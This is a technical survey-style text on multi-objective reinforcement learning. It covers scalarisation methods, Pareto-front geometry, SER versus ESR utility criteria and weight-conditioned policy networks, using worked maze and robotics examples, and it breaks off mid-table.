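With three or more objectives, the condition on ratios matters. Put a third food, lettuce, in the maze, and leave only two stashes, with (hay, carrot, lettuce) rewards of (0.6, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 1). A user starts with one set of weights, decides that hay matters more, and has two ways to raise its weight from 0.2 to 0.3:

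| Weights on hay, carrot, lettuce | Score of (0.6, 1, 0) | Score of (0.5, 0, 1) | Hay received |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), the original | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| (0.3, 0.35, 0.35), ratio of the others kept | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), all taken from carrot | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the weight on hay goes up but the amount of hay goes down. The stash with more hay had scored highest mainly because of its carrot, and it lost that advantage when the user moved weight from carrot to hay. The general inequality still holds, because the weight on carrot went down and the amount of carrot fell by much more than the amount of hay.

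An interface with one slider per objective can avoid this by lowering all the other weights in proportion when the user raises one. If the user chooses which weights to lower, the result in the last row can occur even with a perfect solver.

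## Trade-offs that no weight vector selects

By adjusting weights, a user can only reach policies that are best for at least one weight vector. In Deep Sea Treasure, where a submarine trades time against treasure, that leaves two policies out of ten. Researchers have known about this limit since at least 2008. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) write in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* that linear scalarisation cannot find deterministic policies whose returns lie in concave regions of the Pareto front.

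### Dents in the front

A concave region is a stretch of the front that lies below the straight line between two other points on it. In Deep Sea Treasure, the whole front is one concave region. The bottom row of the table gives the height of the straight line from the nearest treasure to the farthest.

| Moves | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
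| Treasure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |
| Straight line | 1 | 15 | 28 | 42 | 49 | 56 | 83 | 90 | 110 | 124 |

Suppose C is a value vector in a dent between A and B. Then some point on the line, αA + (1 − α)B, is at least as high as C on every objective. For any weights w,

w·C ≤ α(w·A) + (1 − α)(w·B),

and the right-hand side is an average of two scores, so it can't exceed the larger one. Whatever the weights, A or B scores at least as well as C. In a picture, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum pushes that line outwards until it last touches the front, and a straight line can't reach the bottom of a dent.

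In Deep Sea Treasure, the weights decide only whether the submarine goes to the nearest treasure or the farthest. Without discounting, the two tie when the weight on time is about 0.87. With a discount factor of 0.9, they tie at about 0.70. In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé used that discount factor and tried 11 evenly spaced weights. Their linear learner found one policy for the first seven weights and the other for the last four, so it switched between 0.6 and 0.7, consistent with the calculated tie.

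Dents also appear in ordinary tasks, not just artificial ones like Deep Sea Treasure. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, describe a taxi that serves two neighbourhoods and has three time intervals left. It can give three rides in the first neighbourhood, one in each, or two in the second, for returns of (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). No weights select the balanced option. It comes closest when the weight on the first neighbourhood is 0.4, where it scores 1 and the other two score 1.2. The dent arises because driving between neighbourhoods uses up an interval, and many tasks have a similar penalty for switching.

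### Randomising fills the dents

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the value vectors of stationary policies form a convex set if the policies may be stochastic. Researchers had assumed for more than a decade that the set was irregular. Because it is convex, every Pareto-optimal value vector is best for some weight vector, which seems to contradict the claim that no weight vector selects certain trade-offs.

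Any average of two achievable value vectors is also achievable. One proof uses a table of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A table is achievable if it satisfies a set of linear equations that balance the flow into each state against the flow out. Any average of two achievable tables satisfies the same equations, so it is achievable too. Dividing each entry by the total for its state gives the action probabilities of a stationary policy that produces the table. The policy's value vector is the sum of the entries weighted by the rewards, so averaging two tables also averages their value vectors.

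Luo and Pappas (2026) prove the corresponding result for long-run average costs in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*. Here too, neighbouring policies differ in one state, so the agent needs to randomise only there. They also show how to calculate the probability, which depends on how often each policy visits that state. Suppose the first policy spends 20% of its time there and the second spends 60%. To get a value halfway between those of the two policies, the agent should take the first policy's action on 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 25% of its visits, not 50%.

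The two results are compatible because they concern different sets of policies. In the guinea pig's maze, going to stash 1 a quarter of the time and to stash 3 otherwise gives an average of (0.7, 0.45), which is better than stash 4's (0.7, 0.4). Once policies can choose at random, stash 4 is no longer Pareto-optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, though weights still never select it.

Weights also don't reliably select the mixture that replaced it. The mixture is best only when the hay weight is exactly 0.6, and at that weight stash 1, stash 3 and every mixture of the two also score 0.6. Lu and colleagues point out that almost every weight vector selects a corner of the set, where the policy is deterministic. They also note that the rare vectors that make a point between corners optimal make the whole face containing it optimal, so the algorithm may return any policy on that face.

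Their running example shows how easily this can happen. It has two states with two actions each, and the agent has a 50% chance of staying where it is whatever it does. The rewards are (1, 5) or (5, 1) in the first state and (10, 1) or (5, 2) in the second. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a start in the first state, three deterministic policies are on the convex hull:

| Weight on the first objective | Value vector selected |
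|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | (4, 8.5) |
| 1/6 to 1/2 | (6.5, 8) |
| Above 1/2 | (12.5, 2) |

(The fourth, worth (10, 2.5), lies in a dent, as stash 4 does.) A user might want something near (9.5, 5), halfway between the last two rows. That point is optimal only under equal weights, which are an ordinary choice. But a user who states equal weights may get anything from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2), and one who puts a weight of 0.501 on the first objective gets (12.5, 2).

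So linear weights can in principle cover the whole front, but in practice they reach only a handful of points. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes linear scalarisation over stochastic policies as complete but "less controllable".

### Paying the agent to randomise

Lu and colleagues' remedy is to add a strongly concave term to every reward. Their algorithm, CAPQL (concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning), uses entropy, which is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. For weights w it maximises

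E[ Σ γᵗ (w·rₜ + αH(π(sₜ))) ],

where H is the entropy of the action probabilities in the current state and α sets the size of the bonus. Two policies that used to tie now score less than a suitable mixture of them, so each weight vector has a single best value vector. Lu and colleagues prove that this vector moves continuously as the weights change, and that some weights reach each point on the front of the modified problem.

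In the two-state example the best probabilities are easy to calculate, because the actions don't affect where the agent goes next. This table gives the values on the original two objectives, leaving out the bonus:

| Weight on the first objective | No bonus | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (6.5, 8) | (6.6, 7.9) | (7.9, 6.2) |
| 0.45 | (6.5, 8) | (7.2, 7.3) | (8.5, 5.7) |
| 0.5 | Anything in between | (9.5, 5.0) | (9.2, 5.1) |
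| 0.55 | (12.5, 2) | (11.8, 2.7) | (9.9, 4.5) |
| 0.6 | (12.5, 2) | (12.4, 2.1) | (10.5, 3.9) |

With α = 0.2, the jump at 0.5 becomes a steep slope, and a user who wants (9.5, 5) can get it. With α = 1, the slope is gentler, but the policies are worse. A user whose utility is linear with a weight of 0.6 gets a score of 7.84 when 8.3 was available. The agent does worse on both objectives than the best mixtures because it acts more randomly.

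Lu and colleagues tested CAPQL on four simulated robots, with five training runs each. It had the highest average weighted return on all four, and its results varied much less between runs than those of another method that used continuous movements. The other two methods were at a disadvantage because they had to choose from five settings per joint. On a hopping robot, a larger α made training faster and steadier, but the final return fell at 0.8, the largest value tested.

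These results support the claim that a continuous target is easier to learn. They don't show that users get the trade-off they had in mind, because the score was the weighted return. All the test weights were also within 22.5 degrees of equal weights, so the results don't cover users who strongly favor one objective.

### The average run and the single run

Randomising improves averages, and not everybody cares about averages. A non-linear utility function u can be applied at two different points, which gives two criteria. If G is the vector of returns from one run, they are

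SER: u(E[G])  and  ESR: E[u(G)].

The scalarised expected return (SER) is the utility of the average return over runs, while the expected scalarised return (ESR) is the average of each run's utility. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates SER with a company that processes many videos every day and cares about its average power use and speed. Its example for ESR is a patient who will undergo a treatment once and gets no benefit from other patients' better outcomes.

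Now suppose a guinea pig's utility is the amount of carrot if hay is at least 0.7, and zero otherwise.

| Choice | Average (hay, carrot) | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stash 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Stash 3 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| Stash 4 | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Stash 1 a quarter of the time, stash 3 otherwise | (0.7, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0 |

The mixture is the best choice under SER but worthless under ESR, because the animal finds either enough hay and no carrot or plenty of carrot and too little hay. Only stash 4 has any value under ESR.

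Under ESR, the utility of a coin toss between two policies is the average of their utilities, so it can never exceed that of the better policy. This undermines the usual reason for discarding stash 4, which is that a coin toss between its neighbours does better. A convex coverage set omits this user's best policy and contains no equally good substitute. Even the full list of value vectors may not be enough, since two policies with the same average returns can have very different returns from run to run.

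*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which each criterion selects a different policy. The agent has three actions, and the utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two returns, which ranks outcomes by the product of the returns. The best linear policy takes the first or the third action, with a product of 9. The best policy under ESR takes the second, with a product of 16. The best policy under SER chooses between the first and the third with equal probability, because the product of the average returns is 25. Returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) would produce these numbers. Peng and colleagues note that for a concave utility function like this one, SER is always at least as high as ESR, so a high SER does not guarantee high utility in a single run.

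Mertens and colleagues argue that ESR and SER are not enough, because utility sometimes depends on individual steps. A car that hits something hard may injure people, but many gentle bumps don't do the same harm as one violent crash. Their main example is a work schedule that assigns three employees to three tasks involving toxic substances. A large dose in one day is harmful, which calls for a utility function applied at every step. A large total over a month is also harmful, which calls for ESR if a run lasts a month. A high average over many months is harmful too, and this calls for SER. A responsible employer cares about all three, but ESR and SER each cover only one.

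### Utility functions other than weighted sums

The best-known replacement for the weighted sum is Chebyshev scalarisation. It starts from an ideal point z, which is at least as good as the best value of each objective, and picks the policy that minimises

max over i of wᵢ |Vᵢ − zᵢ|,

the largest weighted shortfall. Points with equal scores now form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and a corner can reach into a dent. With an ideal point of (1, 1), the maze divides like this:

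| Hay weight h | Below 0.29 | 0.29 to 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.77 | Above 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Stash 2 | Stash 3 | Stash 4 | Stash 1 |

Stash 4 falls short of the ideal point by 0.3 of hay and 0.6 of carrot, so weights of 2/3 and 1/3 make its two weighted shortfalls equal. In general, weights in inverse proportion to a Pareto-optimal point's shortfalls will select that point, though another may tie with it. The weights now represent how the user wants to divide the shortfall between objectives, rather than exchange rates. This may be closer to what people mean by importance, but the selected point depends on where the ideal point is.

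Van Moffaert and colleagues used this rule to choose actions in Deep Sea Treasure and found eight of the ten policies. They also report that a single training run with fixed weights of (0.4, 0.6) passed through six optimal policies, while linear weights always led to the farthest treasure. They count this as an advantage because it gives the user more policies to choose from, but it is a defect for a user who wants the weights to determine the behaviour.

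This learner, too, applied the rule state by state. Qiu and colleagues instead minimise the largest shortfall of the whole policy, for stochastic policies. The largest of several shortfalls equals their weighted average under the weights that maximise it, so the method alternates between improving the policy and adjusting this second set of weights. It needs on the order of 1/ε² runs to get within ε of the best score. In one version, the agent explores first and can then compute a policy for any number of user preferences without exploring again. Qiu and colleagues also analyse a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule, which is better at separating Pareto-optimal policies from those that only tie on the largest shortfall.

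Other utility functions express fairness, with each objective standing for a different person. Peng and colleagues use the family

( (r₁ᵖ + … + r_dᵖ) / d )^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, known as Nash social welfare, which is zero if anybody gets nothing. As p falls towards minus infinity it becomes egalitarian welfare, the return of the worst-off person.

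*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) turns maximizing egalitarian welfare under SER into a search for the weight vector that minimizes the upper envelope V*(w). In Lu and colleagues' example, the minimum is 7.25, at equal weights, and the fairest policy gives both objectives 7.25. But with equal weights, the solver can return anything between (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2). The search finds the highest value that the worst-off objective can get, and a further step has to find the mixture that achieves it.

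The same rule can protect against uncertainty about the environment. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats each objective as the return under one possible model, so maximising the lowest return guards against the worst model.

Thresholds are the third common type. Under thresholded lexicographic ordering, the agent maximises one objective among the policies that reach a minimum level on the others. The guinea pig that wants 0.7 of hay before it cares about carrot has roughly this preference.

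### Why the past starts to matter

Ordinary value iteration assumes that the best way to continue depends only on the current state, an assumption that fails when utility is non-linear. In an example from Peng and colleagues, utility is the product of two returns, and the agent can still earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0). If it has collected nothing so far, the first is better, with a product of 1 rather than 0. But if it has already collected (0, 10), the totals become (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so the second is better although the state is the same. The balanced taxi has the same difficulty because it must first give a ride in its starting neighbourhood and later leave from the same place.

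Under ESR the cure is to make the reward so far part of the state. Peng and colleagues define V(s, R, t) as the best expected utility from state s with accumulated reward R and t steps left out of T. At the end, V(s, R, 0) = u(R). Before that,

V(s, R, t) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, R + γ^(T−t) r(s, a), t − 1),

where P gives the probability of each next state. This is an ordinary backup on a larger set of states, and the maximum is again taken over single numbers.

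The accumulated reward vector R can take many possible values, so Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI) rounds each entry down to a multiple of a fixed interval. If the utility function is smooth, a small enough interval keeps the loss below any chosen limit. But the number of rounded vectors grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With 100 time steps and an interval of 1, each state needs up to 10,000 of them for two objectives and 10 billion for five. The guarantee also doesn't cover utility functions with a hard threshold, because they aren't smooth.

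In a simulated taxi service on a 15-by-15 grid, with each queue of passengers as an objective, RAVI compared like this with four simpler methods on Nash social welfare:

| Method | 2 queues | 3 queues | 4 queues | 5 queues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVI | 7.56 | 5.00 | 2.19 | 2.31 |
| Alternating between single-objective policies, known model | 6.41 | 3.46 | 1.12 | 0 |
| Alternating between single-objective policies, learned | 5.14 | 3.25 | 0.58 | 0 |
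| Q-learning that takes past rewards into account | 5.34 | 2.80 | 1.60 | 1.18 |
| Equal linear weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Equal weights score zero throughout because they leave at least one queue unserved. RAVI did not always score highest. On egalitarian welfare with two queues, it scored 3.0, while alternating between policies with a known model scored 4.1. An exact solution would score at least as high as any alternative on the criterion it optimizes, so the shortfall must come from the approximation or the implementation.

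Kim and colleagues use the larger state differently. At each step they give the agent a reward of u(R + r) − u(R), the amount by which the latest reward r raises the utility of the running total R. Over a run, these rewards add up to the utility of the final total, apart from a constant, so a standard single-reward algorithm can maximise ESR. Their method learns from a fixed set of recorded data and can also apply a second, concave function to the averages of several such utilities.

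In *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues use a neural network to predict the probability of every combination of future returns on a grid. To choose an action, the agent adds the returns it has already collected to each combination, applies the utility function and averages the results, weighted by their predicted probabilities. This grid also grows quickly, since 50 levels per objective give 2,500 points for two objectives and 125,000 for three.

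### When other runs matter too

Under SER, remembering the current run isn't enough to choose the best action, because an action's value also depends on runs that never reach the current state. If the user accepts a randomised policy, the problem can be solved by optimising over the frequency tables from the convexity proof. The average returns are linear in the table, so maximising a concave utility is a standard convex optimisation problem. Luo and Pappas show that for any strictly increasing utility and K objectives, a mixture of at most K deterministic policies is enough.

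If the user insists on a deterministic policy, learning becomes much harder. Ding and colleagues demonstrate this with a small problem called Space Traders. A ship travels from planet A to planet B and back, and on each leg it can fly directly, take a slower indirect route or teleport. The faster options carry a risk of losing the ship. The user wants the fastest policy whose chance of completing the trip is at least 88%. There are only nine deterministic policies, and the best one flies directly to B and returns indirectly.

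Multi-objective Q-learning found the fastest policy that meets the success target in 1 of 20 training runs. The agent is rewarded for success only when it gets home, so the reward it has received by B doesn't reflect the risk it took on the way. From B, the direct route exceeds the 88% success target and is faster than the indirect one, so the agent always returns directly. Any risk on the way out would then put the whole trip below the target, so the agent learns to fly out indirectly and return directly, which meets the target but takes longer. To choose correctly at B, the agent would have to account for the outbound trips that fail before reaching B.

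Ding and colleagues tried three repairs, each with a learning rate that shrank to zero during training:

- They gave a penalty of −1 for losing the ship, so that the expected reward on arrival at B reflected the risk of the first leg. The agent then found the best policy in all 20 runs. But when they added a stop between the decision and the possible loss, it went back to the wrong policy.
- They had the agent track average returns over all runs, including those that missed the current state. This also worked in all 20 runs, then failed on a variant with the time costs of the two legs swapped.
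- They made the agent commit to one of the nine policies at the start of each run. This worked in all but one trial across every variant, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

They isolated a second problem, errors in the value estimates. With linear utility, an error of ε that makes the agent prefer the wrong action reduces utility by at most ε. With a threshold, the loss has no such limit. Suppose a user wants the highest second objective but suffers a penalty of 100 if the first falls below 8.8. An action worth (10, 5) has a utility of 5, and one worth (8.5, 6) has a utility of −94. If the agent overestimates the first entry of the second action by 0.5, it expects a utility of 6, chooses that action and loses 99 in utility. When Ding and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, which makes the estimates noisier, the agent with the −1 penalty found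 the best policy in only 10 of 20 runs.

Space Traders has two decision points and the study uses one utility function, so the failure rates don't carry over to other tasks. The same cause affects any method that chooses actions from local estimates, because it lacks the same information. Ding and colleagues suggest policy-gradient methods instead, which adjust a whole policy at once.

### What a single reward can express

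Writing a single reward doesn't generally avoid these complications. Skalse and Abate showed that a reward depending only on the current state and action can't reproduce the user's ranking of all policies unless the user's goal amounts to a linear weighting. Such a reward therefore can't express the goal of meeting as many thresholds as possible, except in trivial cases. Similarly, if the goal is to maximise one objective once another has reached a threshold, a single reward is enough only when the two objectives rank policies identically, every policy reaches the threshold, or no policy gets above it.

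The maze gives a quick proof for one case. Under SER, the guinea pig with the hay threshold prefers the mixture to both stash 1 and stash 3. No single reward can express this preference, because the expected return of a mixture is the average of the expected returns of its parts, and an average can't exceed both. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to John Harsanyi's 1955 result in welfare economics that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

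They prove a similar limit for attitudes to risk. Suppose a designer has a reward that measures money and wants one that measures the benefit of money, which rises more slowly as the amount grows. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the new reward ranks all individual runs in the same order as the old one, the new return must equal the old return times a positive constant, plus another constant, so an agent trained on the new reward would take the same risks.

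Both theorems concern rewards that depend on the current state and action. Kim and colleagues' reward also depends on what the agent has collected so far, so it can express any ESR utility function. Adding history to the reward can't express every SER utility function, though. Even if the reward depends on everything that has happened in a run, its expected value for a mixture is the average over the parts, so the mixture can't score higher than both. The guinea pig with the hay threshold prefers the mixture to either part.

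## Training one network that takes the weights as input

Most of the methods described so far produce a set of separate policies. For large problems, many researchers instead train a weight-conditioned policy, a single neural network that takes the weight vector w as input along with the state. The user changes w to get a different trade-off.

Similar weights often call for similar behaviour, so training a separate network for each set of weights repeats a lot of work, as de las Heras Molins and colleagues point out. For example, a walking robot has to learn to balance whether its owner cares more about speed or battery life. A single network can also take less storage. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) reports that one network outperformed ensembles of 200 while using up to 99% fewer parameters. A user can also ask for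 weights not used in training, or change them during a run.

Some researchers doubt that one network is enough. *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced PGMORL, reports that the best policies for controlling a robot fall into several disjoint families, which a single continuous family can't represent well. Liu, Wu and colleagues also warn that a single policy network may not give each user a personalised solution.

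### A continuous network and a map that jumps

As the weight vector w changes, the best value vector stays constant within each weight region and jumps at the boundary. An ordinary neural network's output is a continuous function of its input, so it can change steeply but can't jump. The network has to learn from samples where those steep changes belong.

The best score V*(w) is easier to learn than the separate amounts of hay and carrot because it changes continuously with the weights. In the guinea pig's maze, V* is 0.6 on both sides of the edge at h = 0.6, where h is the weight on hay. The amounts of hay and carrot jump at that edge, so a network that predicts them separately is likely to predict something like their average, (0.8, 0.3), near it. This average has the right score at h = 0.6, but no stash contains those amounts.

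A blurred edge does little harm to a user with linear utility, because the policies on either side score almost the same there. But a blend of two good policies isn't always a good policy. If the network outputs a steering angle, averaging a left turn and a right turn around a tree can steer the car into the tree. If it outputs action probabilities, the animal draws a new action at every step, so it may set off for one stash and then turn back towards another. The mixtures discussed earlier avoid this by choosing one policy at random for each run. CAPQL instead adds an entropy bonus, which makes the target itself continuous.

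When a conditioned network's policy doesn't change with the weights, training may not be at fault. If the same policy is best at both the old and new weights, an exact solver wouldn't switch either. But if any known policy has a higher w·V at the new weights than the network's policy, training has failed to find that better policy or failed to assign it to those weights.

### The training loop

A typical training loop works like this:

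1. Sample a weight vector w, usually at the start of each run.
2. In each state, take the action that the network prefers under w, with some randomness for exploration.
3. Store each step in a memory called a replay buffer, including the state, the action, the reward vector and the next state.
4. Draw old steps from the buffer and relabel them, which means pairing them with other weight vectors.
5. Update the network's estimates for those steps and weights.

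Relabelling is possible because the rewards are vectors. Neither the reward vector nor the next state depends on w, so a run made for one user is also evidence about what another user would get from it. A trip to stash 4 for Chester, who likes only hay, also shows that the trip is worth 0.4 to Milo, who likes only carrot.

This reuse requires an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from actions the current policy would not have chosen. PPO can't reuse old data this way. De las Heras Molins and colleagues use its multi-objective version, MOPPO, in which a second network, the critic, predicts the return on each objective. The algorithm uses these predictions to estimate each action's advantage on each objective, meaning how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. It then takes the weighted sum of the advantages and makes actions with a positive sum more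 likely. The critic predicts unweighted returns, but it also needs w as an input because those returns depend on how the policy will behave under w.

### Conditioned networks and envelope Q-learning

*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) presented an early deep-learning version. Its agent was meant to keep working as prices, and therefore the weights, changed, with no time to compute a full coverage set in advance. The conditioned network takes an image and a weight vector and outputs a vector of values Q(s, a, w) for each action.

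A network trained only on the current weight vector may forget what it learned under earlier ones. Abels and colleagues therefore train on every sampled step with two weight vectors, the current one and a random one from the past, and average the two errors. The replay buffer can also lose useful experience as new runs push out old ones, so Abels and colleagues add a second buffer that favors runs whose returns differ most from the rest. This buffer stores whole runs because a missing step can stop the agent from connecting an early action to a reward at the end.

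The test problem was Minecart, whose default version has seven weight regions. In one region, fuel use is weighted so heavily that the best policy is to collect nothing, so an agent that stays at its base there is following its weights correctly, even if it looks broken.

The conditioned network still learned about each weight vector mostly in isolation. To compute the target for w, it looked at the next state s′ and chose the action a′ with the highest w·Q(s′, a′, w). Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, also search over other weight vectors w′. Their method, envelope Q-learning, uses the target

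y = r + γQ(s′, a*, w*), where (a*, w*) maximises w·Q(s′, a′, w′) over a′ and w′.

Here w′ determines which policy the agent would follow from s′ onwards, while w still determines the score. Suppose the network's best plan for h = 0.5 currently leads to stash 4, which scores 0.55, but its plan for h = 0.45 leads to stash 3. The conditioned network's update would pass back (0.7, 0.4), the value of stash 4. The envelope update also evaluates the plan for h = 0.45, which scores 0.6 at h = 0.5, so it passes back (0.6, 0.6), the value of stash 3.

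This is close to convex hull value iteration, but it uses the network's outputs for all w′ instead of a stored set of vectors. It is also generalised policy improvement applied to policies that share one network. Searching every w′ is infeasible, so in practice the maximum covers only the weight vectors sampled for the current update.

Yang, Sun and Narasimhan prove that the exact version converges and that each sweep multiplies the largest error in w·Q by at most γ. The guarantee applies only to the scores w·Q, so when two policies tie, the value vector may be that of either policy.

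With a neural network, the jumps make the error surface rough. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan therefore start by minimising the squared error in the whole vector and gradually shift to minimising |w·y − w·Q|, the error in the score. The second error is smoother, but it can be small even when the hay and carrot estimates are both wrong, because their errors can cancel out.

"A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation" compares envelope Q-learning with a baseline that it describes as equivalent to the conditioned network with its diverse buffer. Each figure averages five runs. The coverage score combines the share of the optimal solutions that the agent found with the share of its solutions that were optimal. A perfect score is 1.

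| Task | Measure | Conditioned network | Envelope Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure, convex version | Coverage | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Fruit tree, 6 objectives, 64 solutions | Coverage | 0.914 | 0.987 |
| Restaurant booking dialogue | Average utility | 2.38 | 2.65 |
| Super Mario Bros., 5 objectives | Average utility | 163 | 321 |

The gain is negligible on Deep Sea Treasure and clear on the fruit tree, where the agent must distinguish many solutions. The Super Mario results varied a lot, with standard deviations of 78 and 147. Every fruit on the tree is best for some weight vector, so any missing solution there is a training failure. The tasks therefore test how well the network learns the convex hull but do not test trade-offs that lie off the hull.

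Both methods are now mainly of historical interest for robotics because they choose an action by comparing the values of all actions, which is impossible when a joint can take any angle. Their successors keep a weight-conditioned critic but add a second network that outputs the action. CAPQL and GPI-PD, a deep-learning relative of GPI-LS, work this way and reuse old data. Other recent methods build on PPO.

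### Matching a direction

A user who sets weights of 0.65 and 0.35 may expect returns in roughly that ratio. PD-MORL, a method from 2022, steers the agent towards that ratio. When it compares actions, it multiplies the weighted sum w·q by the cosine of the angle between w and the value vector q. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For robots with continuous movements, PD-MORL also penalises the angle in the training loss.

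In the maze, this changes the choice at a hay weight of 0.65:

| Stash | Reward | w·V | Cosine | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.650 | 0.880 | 0.572 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.350 | 0.474 | 0.166 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.600 | 0.958 | 0.575 |
| 4 | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.595 | 1.000 | 0.595 |

The weighted sum chooses stash 1, but the product chooses stash 4, which no weighted sum can select. With stash 4, a user whose utility is linear loses 0.055, while someone who wanted about two-thirds hay gets almost exactly that. Perfect training would not change these results, because the two rules have different optima.

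Direction alone would be a poor guide, because (0.1, 0.1) points the same way as (0.6, 0.6). Direction also depends on the objectives' units, and no vector of non-negative weights points towards a return such as (10, −5), where the second objective is a penalty. To deal with scale, PD-MORL first trains on a few chosen weight vectors, then interpolates between the directions of the resulting returns. It aligns the values with these interpolated directions instead of with w.

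In longer tasks, the product shares a weakness with Chebyshev scalarisation. It is not linear in q, so applying it state by state may not give the policy that is best from the start state.

### When objectives pull the network in different directions

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization*, also aim to control where on the front the agent ends up. Their framework, PCRL, trains a conditioned policy to produce returns within a region of the front that matches the user's preference. According to the paper's lay summary, linear scalarisation reaches only some optimal solutions and can't guarantee a desired trade-off. This would be true even with perfect training. The summary also criticises earlier methods because the objectives' gradients conflict, which is a problem with the training process.

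A gradient is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to raise an objective fastest. Suppose a network has two parameters, and the gradients of its two objectives are (4, 0) and (−1, 1). With equal weights, the combined step is (1.5, 0.5). The change in each objective is approximately the dot product of this step and that objective's gradient, so the first objective rises by about 6 and the second falls by about 1.

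Multi-objective optimisers can combine the gradients differently. One well-known rule uses the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients, here about (0.15, 0.77), which raises both objectives by about 0.62. Repeating such steps leads towards the Pareto front, but where they arrive depends largely on where the network started, so the optimiser also needs to account for the trade-off the user requested. Yang, Zhou and colleagues propose an optimiser that adds a preference-based regulariser, an extra term that favours that trade-off. They prove results about its convergence and controllability, and report better controllability than earlier methods on tasks with up to six objectives.

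Ambadkar and colleagues describe PCRL less favourably, as a correction to the gradients of an objective that is still the weighted sum. That description fits the step that combines gradients better than the regulariser, because if the regulariser keeps returns in a requested region, the agent is no longer simply maximising w·V. Ambadkar and colleagues also object that each update requires solving a small optimisation problem, which takes extra computation.

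Conflicting gradients are a training failure only if they leave the network with a lower weighted sum than it could have reached. In the example, a user with equal weights and linear utility would give up 1 unit of the second objective to gain 6 of the first. Refusing every step that lowers an objective would slow the agent's progress toward that user's best policy.

### Applying the weights later

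Ambadkar and colleagues argue that PPO-based methods apply the weights too early. Their own method, D³PO, changes the order of two operations. To follow the argument, one needs to know how PPO limits its updates. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the updated network divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be the action's advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

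where clip restricts ρ to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, making a good action more than 20% likelier earns no further credit.

Earlier methods combine the advantages into w·A and then apply this formula once. D³PO applies the formula to each objective separately and then weights the results. In tests by Ambadkar and colleagues, summing first cancelled 50–65% of the total size of the advantages, and the gradients of different objectives opposed each other in roughly 30–55% of training steps.

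Much of this cancellation, which the paper treats as lost information, follows from the weights themselves. If an action has advantages of +1 and −1 and the user weights the objectives equally, the user is indifferent to the action, and zero is the right signal. According to the paper's own analysis, late weighting cancels in exactly the same way until the clipping takes effect.

The methods differ once an update passes the limit. Suppose the advantages are +3 and −1, the weights are equal, and ρ = 1.3. With early weighting, the combined advantage is +1, and the gradient is zero because the update is past the limit. With late weighting, the first objective contributes nothing for the same reason, but the second still lowers the action's probability. The signal that D³PO preserves therefore discourages an action that is good on balance. It is probably better to think of late weighting as a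 stronger restraint on large updates, which can make training more stable.

D³PO's other addition addresses collapse, in which the network behaves the same way whatever the weights. For each w, the algorithm picks a nearby w′ and adds the penalty

(KL(π_w, π_w′) − α‖w − w′‖₁)²,

where KL measures how much the two action distributions differ and ‖w − w′‖₁ adds up the changes in the weights. The penalty is zero when behaviour changes in proportion to the weights.

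Ambadkar and colleagues tested both parts on three two-objective robots with a reduced training budget. The table gives expected utility.

| Version | Humanoid | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full D³PO | 511 | 247 | 314 |
| Weights applied early | 287 | 238 | 271 |
| No diversity penalty | 383 | 242 | 309 |

Removing either part left a front with a single point on the humanoid but made little difference on the hopper. The strength of the penalty hardly mattered, with expected utility on the humanoid between 507 and 511 for strengths from 0.01 to 1. So late weighting helps in practice, even if the explanation in terms of lost information is only partly right.

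With the full budget of five million steps, D³PO had the highest expected utility on every robot task and on a building-heating task. The main comparisons were:

| Task | Objectives | CAPQL | PCRL | C-MORL | D³PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
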